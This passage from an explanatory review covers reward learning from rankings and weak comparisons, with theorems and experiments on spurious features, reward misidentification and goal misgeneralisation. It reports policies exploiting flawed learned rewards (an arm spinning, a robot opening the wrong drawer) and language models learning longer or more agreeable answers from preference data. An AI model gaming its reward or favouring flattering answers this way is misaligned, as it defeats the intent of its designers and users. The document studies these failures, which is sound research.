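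The feature gap can also be as large as 100 if the features lie between 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can make this gap small if the learner recovers the reward perfectly. With an imperfect reward, even a policy that maximises the learned reward may have very different feature totals from the optimal policy's. But the proof doesn't depend on the gap for such a policy, because its w · Φ is at least as high as the optimal policy's, so the first part of its shortfall is zero or negative. Only the error term remains, and the largest tolerable error is the demonstrator's shortfall times (1 − γ)/2. The table assumes that the best possible return is 90.

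| Demonstrator's average return | Shortfall | Errors must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 88 | 2 | 0.01 |

A poor demonstrator thus leaves a lot of room for error, provided that no state exceeds the limit.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A policy can beat the demonstrator even when the condition fails. If the learned reward is too low by 0.01 in every state, the formula still gives a loss of 2, even though a constant error doesn't change which policy is best in the endless tasks the theorem covers. A learned reward can also be far off and still rank the options correctly, as in the earlier example, where outcomes worth 10, 9 and 0 received scores of 10, 1 and 0.

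The loss from a single misjudged state depends on how long the policies spend there. If no policy can visit it more than once, an error of 0.5 reduces the return by at most 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent can stay there indefinitely, the state is really worth 0.3 per step, and the learned reward is 0.8. If the best alternative is worth 0.7 per step, the learner stays in the overrated state and gets a return of 30 instead of 70, so a demonstrator with a return of 50 would beat it. The true loss in such a case can approach 50, which is half of what the theorem allows for, because the learned reward can't both overrate and underrate the same state. Experiments with spurious features show that optimisation tends to lead policies to such states.

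Reward errors do harm when they underrate states on the optimal policy's path or overrate states on the learner's path. If the learner surpasses the demonstrator by doing something new, many of these states appear in no ranked trajectory. Some newer guarantees for learning from fixed data do not require accuracy everywhere. The one in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) depends on how well the data cover only the optimal policy's states and actions. It measures coverage by dividing how often a state and action occur together under the optimal policy by how often they do in the data. That ratio is infinite if the optimal policy visits a state that no demonstrator reached, so such a guarantee does not explain extrapolation to new states.

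### What a neural network assumes about unfamiliar states

With known features and a linear reward, the cone condition determines which comparisons carry over to new behaviour. Theorem 1 also allows the features to be a neural network's internal activations, but the network must then compute the right features in unfamiliar states. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) cautions that the usual error bound for linear rewards does not automatically hold when a network learns its features and weights together. If no reward in the chosen class matches the true one, more comparisons may not remove the error.

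Suppose the hopping robot never exceeds 2 metres per second in any recording. One reward rises steadily with speed, while another is identical up to 2 metres per second and then falls, because a faster robot is dangerous. Both predict every comparison between the recordings equally well, but the policies that maximise them are very different.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a general version of this for models that predict numbers. Two functions differ by d on average (as a root mean square) within the training range, and a program sees n observations with random noise of size σ. For any test that tries to tell from these data which function produced them, the probability of a correct answer is, for at least one of the two functions, no more than

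N(√n · d / 2σ)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.01, σ = 1 and 100 observations, the limit is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. With 10,000 observations it is 69%. Outside the training range, the functions can differ by any amount. Comparisons are no more informative in this respect, since two rewards that agree on all the recorded states also agree on how to rank the recordings.

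In their simplest experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on one full period of a sine wave and tested it on the next. Its average error was 0.3% within the training range and 155.9% outside it. When they gave the same network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. The experiment had no noise, so the proposition doesn't apply to it, but the practical problem remained. A polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine wave in the training range diverges from it completely beyond that range.

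Where the data do not determine the learned reward, it depends on the model's design. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of such networks become almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the training data. A straight line extrapolates well if the true reward keeps rising at the same rate, but badly if it levels off or falls. Even for a linear target, the paper's proof of correct extrapolation requires training data in every direction from the origin. In the experiments, networks extrapolated badly when one input never varied or when some inputs were always positive. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations, in which some combinations of features are missing from the data, as when camels appear only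 in deserts. Their theorems concern very wide two-layer networks that learn from numerical targets, so they apply to T-REX only by analogy.

According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), other networks' predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. A reward model that did this would rate all very unfamiliar states about equally and give the policy no direction among them.

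### Why the right features are not enough

Aguilar and colleagues show that supplying the right features, as in the sine experiment, is necessary but not sufficient for extrapolation. They trained models to predict the orbital periods of planets outside the solar system, using planets close to their stars, and tested them on planets farther out. Under Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is linear in the logarithms of distance and stellar mass.

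| Inputs | Model | Error, close planets | Error, distant planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Their logarithms | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Their logarithms | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Even with the right inputs, the network failed because nothing in its design favoured a straight line. The model class has to suit the features, and the data have to cover the space the features span. In an artificial task with d periodic inputs, covering that space took roughly 4ᵈ examples, or about 65,000 for eight inputs.

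Aguilar and colleagues found that partial knowledge of the correct features can increase error. When they supplied the correct features for only some of four interacting inputs, the error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for raw inputs. Features with a frequency 10% too low produced about 30 times the error of the exact features outside the training range but slightly less inside it, so a good fit to the training data didn't show which features were correct.

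The right assumption is necessary, but it doesn't have to come from a designer. A forecasting model trained on many other time series continued the raw sine wave with an error of only 8.9%. But it also continued data from the polynomial as a sine wave, so its success with the sine came from an assumption that happened to be correct.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, go further and argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if its structure is equivalent to the process that generated them. A policy can beat the demonstrator with less than this. In the example above, where the demonstrator falls 30 units short, a reward with errors below 0.15 is good enough. But their experiments help explain why more recordings of the same quality may not extend that accuracy beyond the data. When they raised the number of training points for a small ReLU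 network from 5 to 150, its error within the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The network gained only two bends, going from 10 to 12, but placed them better. This does not correct the straight line that the network follows beyond the last data point.

A partial check is to hold out data from just beyond the edge of the training range. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues had a program choose among four sets of inputs for the sine wave. It chose correctly in 81% of trials when it used ordinary cross-validation, which holds out data from within the range, and in all of them when it used validation near the edge. For ranked behaviour, the equivalent would be to train the reward on the weaker recordings and test it on the best ones. This can expose a wrong extrapolation only if the error already appears in the best recordings.

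### Beating the demonstrator on every feature

A learner can avoid estimating the weights if it is told which features are good and which are bad. Suppose more distance is better and more falls are worse. A policy that covers 7 metres without falling then beats an attempt that covers 5 metres with one fall, however much each feature matters. In general, if bad features are entered as negative numbers so that every weight is positive, improving all the features raises the return whatever the weights are.

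Syed and Schapire turn this into a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the policy's return as low as possible relative to the expert's. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy gains least. The value of the game, v\*, is the largest margin by which any policy can beat the expert on every feature at once. It is never negative, because the learner can match the expert. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for the current weights and shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does poorly. The resulting mixture of policies earns at least the expert's return plus v\*, minus a small error.

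In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a fast but careless expert caused 1.1 collisions per second. Their new algorithm drove just as fast but caused 0.5, while the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's 1.1. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, yet the new algorithm learned from it to drive at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road. The algorithm did exactly the same with no expert, which suggests that the improvement came from the signs of the features and not from the demonstrations. If the signs are unknown, the designer can include each feature twice, once with each sign. Syed and Schapire explain that no policy can then improve on both versions, so the value v\* is zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

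Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, apply the same idea to individual demonstrations. They assume that people demonstrate behaviour they find acceptable, which may be far from optimal. For each cost feature k, such as a lunar lander's distance from its pad, they penalise the learner by

max(0, αₖ · (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

The penalty is zero once the learner's cost is lower by at least 1/αₖ. If it is zero for every feature, the demonstrator would accept the attempt under any non-negative weights and any threshold that the demonstration itself met. If the policy misses the 1/αₖ margin on at least one feature for 10 of 100 demonstrations, their theorem implies, under further assumptions, that the policy will on average satisfy at least 90% of new demonstrations.

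A policy can earn a high return without beating the demonstrations on every feature. When balancing a pole on a cart, T-REX achieved a nearly perfect return of 199 but almost never met this standard, because it moved the cart much more than the demonstrations did. On Hopper, a version of T-REX that used the same cost features reached a return of 2,657, compared with at most 1,470 for Shah and colleagues' method. T-REX could accept a loss on one feature for a larger gain on another. Given recordings of human players on the lunar lander, which averaged 173, one variant of the new method scored 193, and all the other methods and variants did worse than the players.

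The guarantee depends on a complete list of features. Syed and Schapire's error term includes 2/(1 − γ) times the largest part of the reward that the features cannot express, the same form as the error term in Theorem 1. With γ = 0.99, an omission worth 0.5 in one state again makes the bound useless. More of a feature must also always be better or always be worse, so "faster is better" fails if very high speeds are dangerous. In Shah and colleagues' Hopper experiments, GAIL beat demonstrations on every feature more often than any other method, yet its return was 601, compared with 858 for the average demonstration. This may be because costs add up over time, so an attempt that soon ends in a fall collects less of each cost.

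Even with a complete list of features and correct signs, a policy that improves on every feature may not exist. If the hopping robot could cover 20 metres with two falls, its return would be 16 under the true weights, against 3 for the attempt with 5 metres and one fall. The signs alone cannot show that this is an improvement, because the robot falls more often, but comparisons can if they limit how much a fall matters. The two comparisons in the earlier hopping example showed that a fall lowers the return by less than three metres of distance raise it, so 15 extra metres outweigh one extra fall under every set of weights that fits those comparisons.

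## How spurious features mislead a reward learned from rankings

When comparisons don't determine how some trajectories rank, the learned reward may credit a feature that merely accompanies success. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives the example of an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal square on a grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents stop only at the goal, a reward for calm water fits the comparisons. A policy trained on that reward can collect it by standing still anywhere on the grid.

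The task is the same in the recordings and in the later training, so the shift comes from the policy, which learns to do something that no recorded agent did. The researchers trained rewards from five random starting points, and average returns depended mainly on how many of the five rewards assigned value to the spurious feature. On a version of the task with lava, standard reward learning produced an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, so the same procedure found the goal in only some runs.

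### Causes and correlates

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe the problem with a causal diagram. Causal features affect the true reward, and the judge's label depends on the true reward of two trajectories and on the judge's errors. Spurious features don't affect the true reward, but they can correlate with the causal features, either because the two have a common cause or because of how the recordings were collected. The learner receives both kinds of feature and the labels, but no information about which features affect the true reward. A second version adds features that affect the true reward but are missing from the learner's input.

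Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that predicts held-out comparisons well but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. Earlier papers had mentioned individual cases, but theirs was the first systematic study.

### Three robot tasks

The main experiment uses three simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and another robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. Tien and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward for each task and added random actions at six levels from 0% to 100%, as D-REX does. A program then used the true reward to label every pair among 324 recordings, giving 52,326 error-free comparisons. The inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward.

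The recordings without noise already showed good behaviour, so the learned reward only had to avoid rating worse behaviour above the best recording. It did not have to identify anything better than that recording.

The table lists returns in pairs, first for the policy trained on the learned reward and then for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned returns | True returns |
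|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 | −42.7 and −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 | −27 and 129 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 | −47 and 248 |

The failure came from the learned reward rather than the optimiser, because in all three tasks the reward scored the bad policy higher than the successful one. If the optimiser had simply failed to find good behaviour, the successful policy would still have scored higher.

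More comparisons helped only in feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. In reaching, success went from 4% to 5% to 10%, but the true return was worst with the most data. Success in scratching never got above about 1%.

### How a slight correlation takes over

The policy for the reaching task folds the arm and spins it as fast as possible. The learned reward correctly scored a recording of a folded arm lower than one in which the arm reached the target, but it gave a folded, spinning arm a higher score than either. In the recordings, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the network had learned a slight bonus for speed.

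A made-up example shows how such a small error can pass the accuracy test. Suppose the learned reward per step is

−distance + 0.02 × speed

and the true reward is −distance alone. If speeds in the recordings range from 0 to 5, the bonus never exceeds 0.1. It can reverse the order of two recordings only if their average distances differ by less than 0.1, and few held-out pairs are that close. Now let the policy spin the arm at a speed of 200. The bonus is 4 per step. If the arm can never be more than 2 from the target, spinning earns at least 2 per step, and resting exactly on the target earns 0.

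Held-out accuracy measures a feature's influence only over the range of values in the recordings, but the optimiser can leave that range. It will most increase features that can grow without lowering the rest of the learned reward much, such as speed here. In terms of the cone condition, the feature difference between reaching and fast spinning lies far outside the cone of observed differences. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the recorded steps from the policy's steps, and found that in the reaching task the two differed much more when the inputs included irrelevant features.

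### The right feature in the wrong form

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and then on behind the head. This time the learned reward relied on a relevant feature, the difference in position between spoon and mouth. The true reward depends only on the size of that difference, but the learned reward also depended on its sign, so it kept rising as the spoon moved forwards.

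Almost all the recordings approach the mouth from the front, where moving forwards also means moving closer. The two differ only behind the mouth, where there are very few recordings. The scratching robot made the same mistake with its tool. Its learned reward also favoured certain movements of the last two joints, so the end of the arm turned in circles near the itch.

To prevent this, the recordings would have needed some examples with the spoon on the wrong side of the head, labelled as bad. The result did not improve when Tien and colleagues removed every irrelevant input from the feeding task, so a list of the causal features would not have prevented it.

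### What makes misidentification worse

In the reaching task, 8 of the 13 inputs do not appear in the true reward. They are the target's coordinates, the joints' speeds, and the sines and cosines of the joint angles. Performance fell almost linearly as the number of these distractor features grew, and removing all of them improved it drastically. Removing them also raised held-out accuracy slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against them. The joint angles determine where the fingertip is, and they count as spurious only because they add nothing to the reward once the distance and the torques are known.

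Errors by the judge also made the policies worse. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of judge: one who draws labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, one who gives more weight to the end of an attempt, one who skips pairs in which both attempts are bad, and one who picks the wrong attempt 10% of the time. When the judge drew labels at random or skipped bad pairs, held-out accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the policies were far worse. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

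The Bradley–Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, whereas T-REX had tolerated about 15% on Hopper. The figures do not contradict each other, because the tasks and inputs differ, but the tolerance measured on one task evidently does not reliably predict the tolerance on another.

People's ranking errors can also depend on a feature of the attempts, which creates another spurious correlation. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made label errors depend on features of the trajectories in simulated control tasks. In most settings, ordinary preference learning did better than a leading method designed to resist noise. They also found similar errors in labels from language models.

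Larger networks gave steadily better results only on the feeding task with the full set of comparisons. On the reaching task, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the recorded states but worse on the states that the policy visited.

Hiding causal features from the learned reward was very damaging. Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that describe the food from the feeding task, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so good behaviour did not require this information, but learning the reward did. (The 97% is well above the 60% that the learned reward reached in the main experiment on this task, so results varied considerably between versions of the experiment.)

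The scratching task failed for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The inputs contained all of this information, but the network did not learn the combination, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Adding an input for whether the robot had just scratched improved performance drastically. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network instead learns simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory, because each causal feature matters only in certain circumstances.

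### Keeping the policy near the recordings

The damage occurs outside the training data, but penalising the policy for going there made performance even worse in Tien and colleagues' experiments. They subtracted a penalty from the learned reward, based on the classifier that distinguishes recorded steps from the policy's own, and tried weights from 0.01 to 10. They had trained the classifier beforehand and did not update it, so the policy could exploit the classifier as well as the learned reward, by finding states that the classifier wrongly labelled as familiar. They expect that other versions of the penalty could work.

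A version for planners has since had some success. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies robots that search for a good action at every step. The planner generates 256 slight variations of a cloned policy's plan, scores them with the learned reward and executes a weighted average. Harder search puts more weight on the highest-scoring plans.

They prove a limit on the damage:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ · s

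Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the plans, and s measures how unequal the weights are. s is 0 when the weights are equal and about 16 when all the weight is on one of 256 plans. An error that is the same for every plan does no harm. If σ is larger than the spread of the scores, no set of weights guarantees an improvement. Taking the best of N plans becomes riskier as N grows, because s rises roughly with √N while the best score usually rises much more slowly.

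Bakshi and Bose estimated σ from 100 ranked pairs of plans and chose the weights that maximise the guaranteed gain. On two robot-arm tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, the planner achieved 86–94% of the cloned policy's return, so the rule prevented a severe failure but did not improve on plain imitation. Unlike the classifier, the penalty is computed directly from the planner's weights, so the planner cannot exploit it, which may explain the better result. The rule also cannot detect an error that the learned reward shares with the person who ranked the pairs.

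### Replications with people, cameras and real robots

Tien and colleagues used only synthetic labels, but Bakshi and Bose found the same pattern with human labels too. For the drawer task, one of them labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing the true returns, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that were not ties. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 attempts with the gentlest search, but never opened it at any setting they tested beyond a certain search strength. On HalfCheetah, with 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers, harder search lowered the true return from 480 to 262. When the planner used the true reward, the same change in search raised the return from 884 to 980. These experiments do not show which features were responsible, so they are evidence about reward errors in general.

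Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) directly controlled a spurious feature, cube colour, in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always has the same colour, and in the second test the colours are swapped. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards trained on either numerical scene data or camera images.

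| Task | Numerical data | Numerical data, colours swapped | Images | Images, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy of 5% means that the reward almost always follows colour. But a perfect correlation does not always mislead. When pushing was learned from numerical data, the network relied on size, even though colour would have worked equally well in training. The outcome depends on which feature the network learns more easily, and in images that seems to be colour.

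Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the ordinary rewards, as the cone condition predicts when colour and size always change together. Training one reward on all four tasks helped more, because the larger cube is red in two of them and blue in the other two. With images and swapped colours, accuracy rose from 17% to 53% for picking up and from 5% to 59% for pulling.

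A policy can also get better at the task while it learns to exploit the reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots and was trained partly on comparisons of trajectories. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 10% after training on task completion.

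A drawer opens when an attempt succeeds, and Robometer gave high rewards for a drawer opening almost regardless of which drawer the instruction named. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but higher than a failure in which the wrong drawer was opened only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that achieved very little.

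Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. At the optimum, the frequency of an outcome c is

p(c) ∝ p₀(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c]

where p₀ is its initial frequency, r is the score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes grew at the expense of attempts that achieved little. The reward does not even have to rank the wrong drawer above the right one.

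The researchers used this rule to predict the results of a second task before training. A robot had to stack one of two cubes on a block, in three different arrangements. The rule predicted trouble in one arrangement, where the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the rate fell from 18% to zero. The problem disappeared when the researchers digitally returned all objects not named in the instruction to their starting positions before scoring, which supports their explanation of the cause. Robometer learns from labels of progress and success as well as from comparisons, so the experiment does not show how much of the error comes from the comparisons.

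### Results that go the other way

HalfCheetah is a partial exception in Tien and colleagues' results. The reward learned from 780 comparisons was misidentified, but under the one learned from 7,140, the learned policy and the better one scored about equally. With 52,326 comparisons, the better policy scored 816 and the learned one 191. The learned policy was still poor, but this time because the optimiser had failed to find a policy that scored higher under the learned reward. The true reward on this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. This fits T-REX's success on the same robot, and suggests that rankings work best when one visible feature dominates the true reward.

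More comparisons also stopped hard search from lowering the return in one of Bakshi and Bose's tasks, the drawer task. Hard search lowered the return there with 500 synthetic comparisons, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. On the plate task, hard search still lowered the return with 2,000 comparisons, from 977 to 319.

*Robometer* (2026) reports that rewards that scored better on tests consistently led to more successful policies. The researchers improved the reward model by adding comparisons and recordings of failures, and policies also learned faster on two tasks. Failures may be especially useful because they show how an attempt can partly succeed and still go wrong.

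Tests by another team were less favourable. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer to four groups of simulated tasks and added its progress estimates to a simple reward for completing the task. Compared with the simple reward alone, success rose in two groups and fell in the other two.

They also compared different kinds of training label on four tasks. Policies averaged 19.6% success over training when their reward was learned only from the timing of successful demonstrations. Adding comparisons of whole trajectories gave 19.4%, while adding comparisons between moments within a trajectory gave 36.7%. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, comparing moments marks the drop as a setback, which a preference for the whole attempt does not do.

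### When the reward is right and the policy learns the wrong goal

A policy can pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the game CoinRun, which rewards it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

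Both failures start with features that occur together in training, but one affects the policy and the other affects the reward. In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin still gets no reward, so measuring reward on new levels exposes the failure. A misidentified reward gives the spinning arm a high score, and further training on it makes the arm spin faster. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure there, without any labelling. New situations help correct a misidentified reward only if a judge also compares the behaviour in them.

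*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralisation to training in which the true goal and the proxy rarely lead to different behaviour. It recommends searching for situations where the agent's return falls far short of the best achievable. If the reward was misidentified, this search would measure the shortfall using the wrong reward. Reward misidentification and goal misgeneralisation can also occur together, and a policy may misgeneralise even when its reward was learned perfectly.

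In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which of two features an agent pursues when they always occur together. They trained agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. Some agents learned one goal and others learned two in succession. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object predicted them in about 90% of held-out pairs.

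Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red diamond was influenced more by the colour than by the shape. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The result depends on how readily the network picks up the particular shapes and colours, and there is evidently no general rule that shape beats colour.

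The order of training also matters. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model in which each feature has a value and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally noticeable. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent first trains on a red diamond, red and diamond get 2 each. Training on a red cross then adds only the missing 2, split equally between red and cross. Red ends up at 3 and cross at 1, while diamond stays at 2. The full model adds parameters for how noticeable and how similar the features are. With 57 fitted parameters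 for all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in about 79% of the clear cases, excluding attempts where the agent reached neither object.

These agents always trained on the correct reward, so the results are about policies and apply to reward networks only by analogy. Brown and Young also used one network design, one training algorithm and a single run for each training history. They attribute the strong influence of shape to that kind of network.

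## Learning from comparisons of weak answers in language models

A language model can learn from comparisons among mediocre answers to write better answers than any of those compared. It can also learn to write longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable answers instead of better ones, because the better answers in the comparisons often have these traits too.

### Summaries that beat the human references

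*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early success from OpenAI. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward to them with the Bradley–Terry model, and trained language models on that reward with PPO. Judges compared the models' summaries with those written by the posters. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times larger that imitated the posters' summaries 43% of the time.

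The trained models also wrote longer summaries. Judges still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length, down from roughly 70%.

This was not strictly extrapolation, because the judges compared the authors' summaries and samples from the improving model as well as weaker attempts. The reward could therefore be learned partly from summaries that were already better than the references. The references were not a high standard either, as judges gave full marks to 23% of them, compared with 45% of the larger model's summaries.

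### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran a stricter test. They propose that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model that already writes answers as good as either. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward network. The reward of an answer y is instead

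r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the return. Training then makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each prompt, a small model wrote the preferred answer and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer. Nobody judged the answers, and the labels were based only on the assumption that the larger model's was better.

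| Source of the comparisons | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, mostly from much stronger models and ranked by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

More than a third of the average gain in the first row comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and style may matter. Without that benchmark, the average still rises by more than 4 points. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, the student improved from 31.2 to 42.6 but did not surpass its source, the 3B Qwen model, which scored 63.1. There is clearer evidence that a student can surpass its source on the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, where the student rose from 76.0 to 81.5 using preferred answers from a Llama model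 that scored 75.7.

Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from older, weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while learning from comparisons between the answers raised it to 64.5. Training the model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model from the same family raised the average to 64.3, and reversing those labels lowered it to 63.2.

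A positive difference in quality between the two answers does not always improve the student. Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, the student's gains grew with the difference until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because DPO lowered the probability of both answers when both were much better than the student's own.

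### Later tests on reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between comparison and imitation in models that reason step by step. Training an 8B student to prefer a 7B model's answers over a 3B model's taught it about as much as training it to prefer correct answers by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 over incorrect ones. Training it to imitate the 7B model's answers made it worse.

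Lee and colleagues also varied whether the preferred and rejected answers were correct. The student started at about 71.1% on mathematics and reached 73.0% when it learned to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. Every other combination, including incorrect over correct, also brought it to at least 71.9%. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The improvement from reversed labels could also mean that part of the gain comes from the training itself rather than the comparisons.

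Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, raised Qwen3-8B's score on four benchmarks from 72.5 to 77.2 by training it on pairs of answers from two weaker models. The method assumes that the answer from the larger of the two models is better, and they checked this against known solutions. In every set they examined, fewer than a quarter of the pairs contained exactly one correct answer. On the reasoning tasks, the larger model was correct in about two thirds of these. The labels were therefore noisy, but the larger models were still better on average. Training on pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of search agents that learned with simulated search engines, lowered the student's score on a search benchmark by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the larger and smaller ZeroSearch models had adapted to simulations of different difficulty, so their answers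 differed in unhelpful ways.

### Why shared faults cancel

Suppose two answers to a maths question each have five sentences of padding, but the better one has four correct steps and the worse one has two. The feature difference, in correct steps and sentences of padding, is (2, 0). A model that imitates the better answer learns to pad, even though the comparison contains no information about padding.

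Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, where a classifier labels an input yes or no by the sign of a weighted sum. The student has weights θ₀, and two teachers have weights θ₁ and θ₂, with the first teacher more accurate. For each input, training makes the first teacher's label more probable and the second teacher's less probable. If they agree, the two effects cancel and the student does not change. On average, each step moves the student's weights in the direction

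θ₁/‖θ₁‖ − θ₂/‖θ₂‖

Errors the teachers share cancel out in this difference. What remains points partly towards the true weights, even if the student is already more accurate than both teachers, but it also contains the errors the teachers do not share. When there are many weights, these random errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's own errors and seldom reinforce them. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

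However, the improvement may be tiny. With typical teachers in this example, the formula implies that accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely in the same direction, accuracy falls to about 57%, below both teachers, because their unshared errors accumulate. The theorem explains why weak comparisons can help a stronger student, but not why the gains in language models are so large. It also treats the teachers' errors as random, whereas two real models may differ in the same irrelevant way on almost every question.

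### When the difference points to a spurious feature

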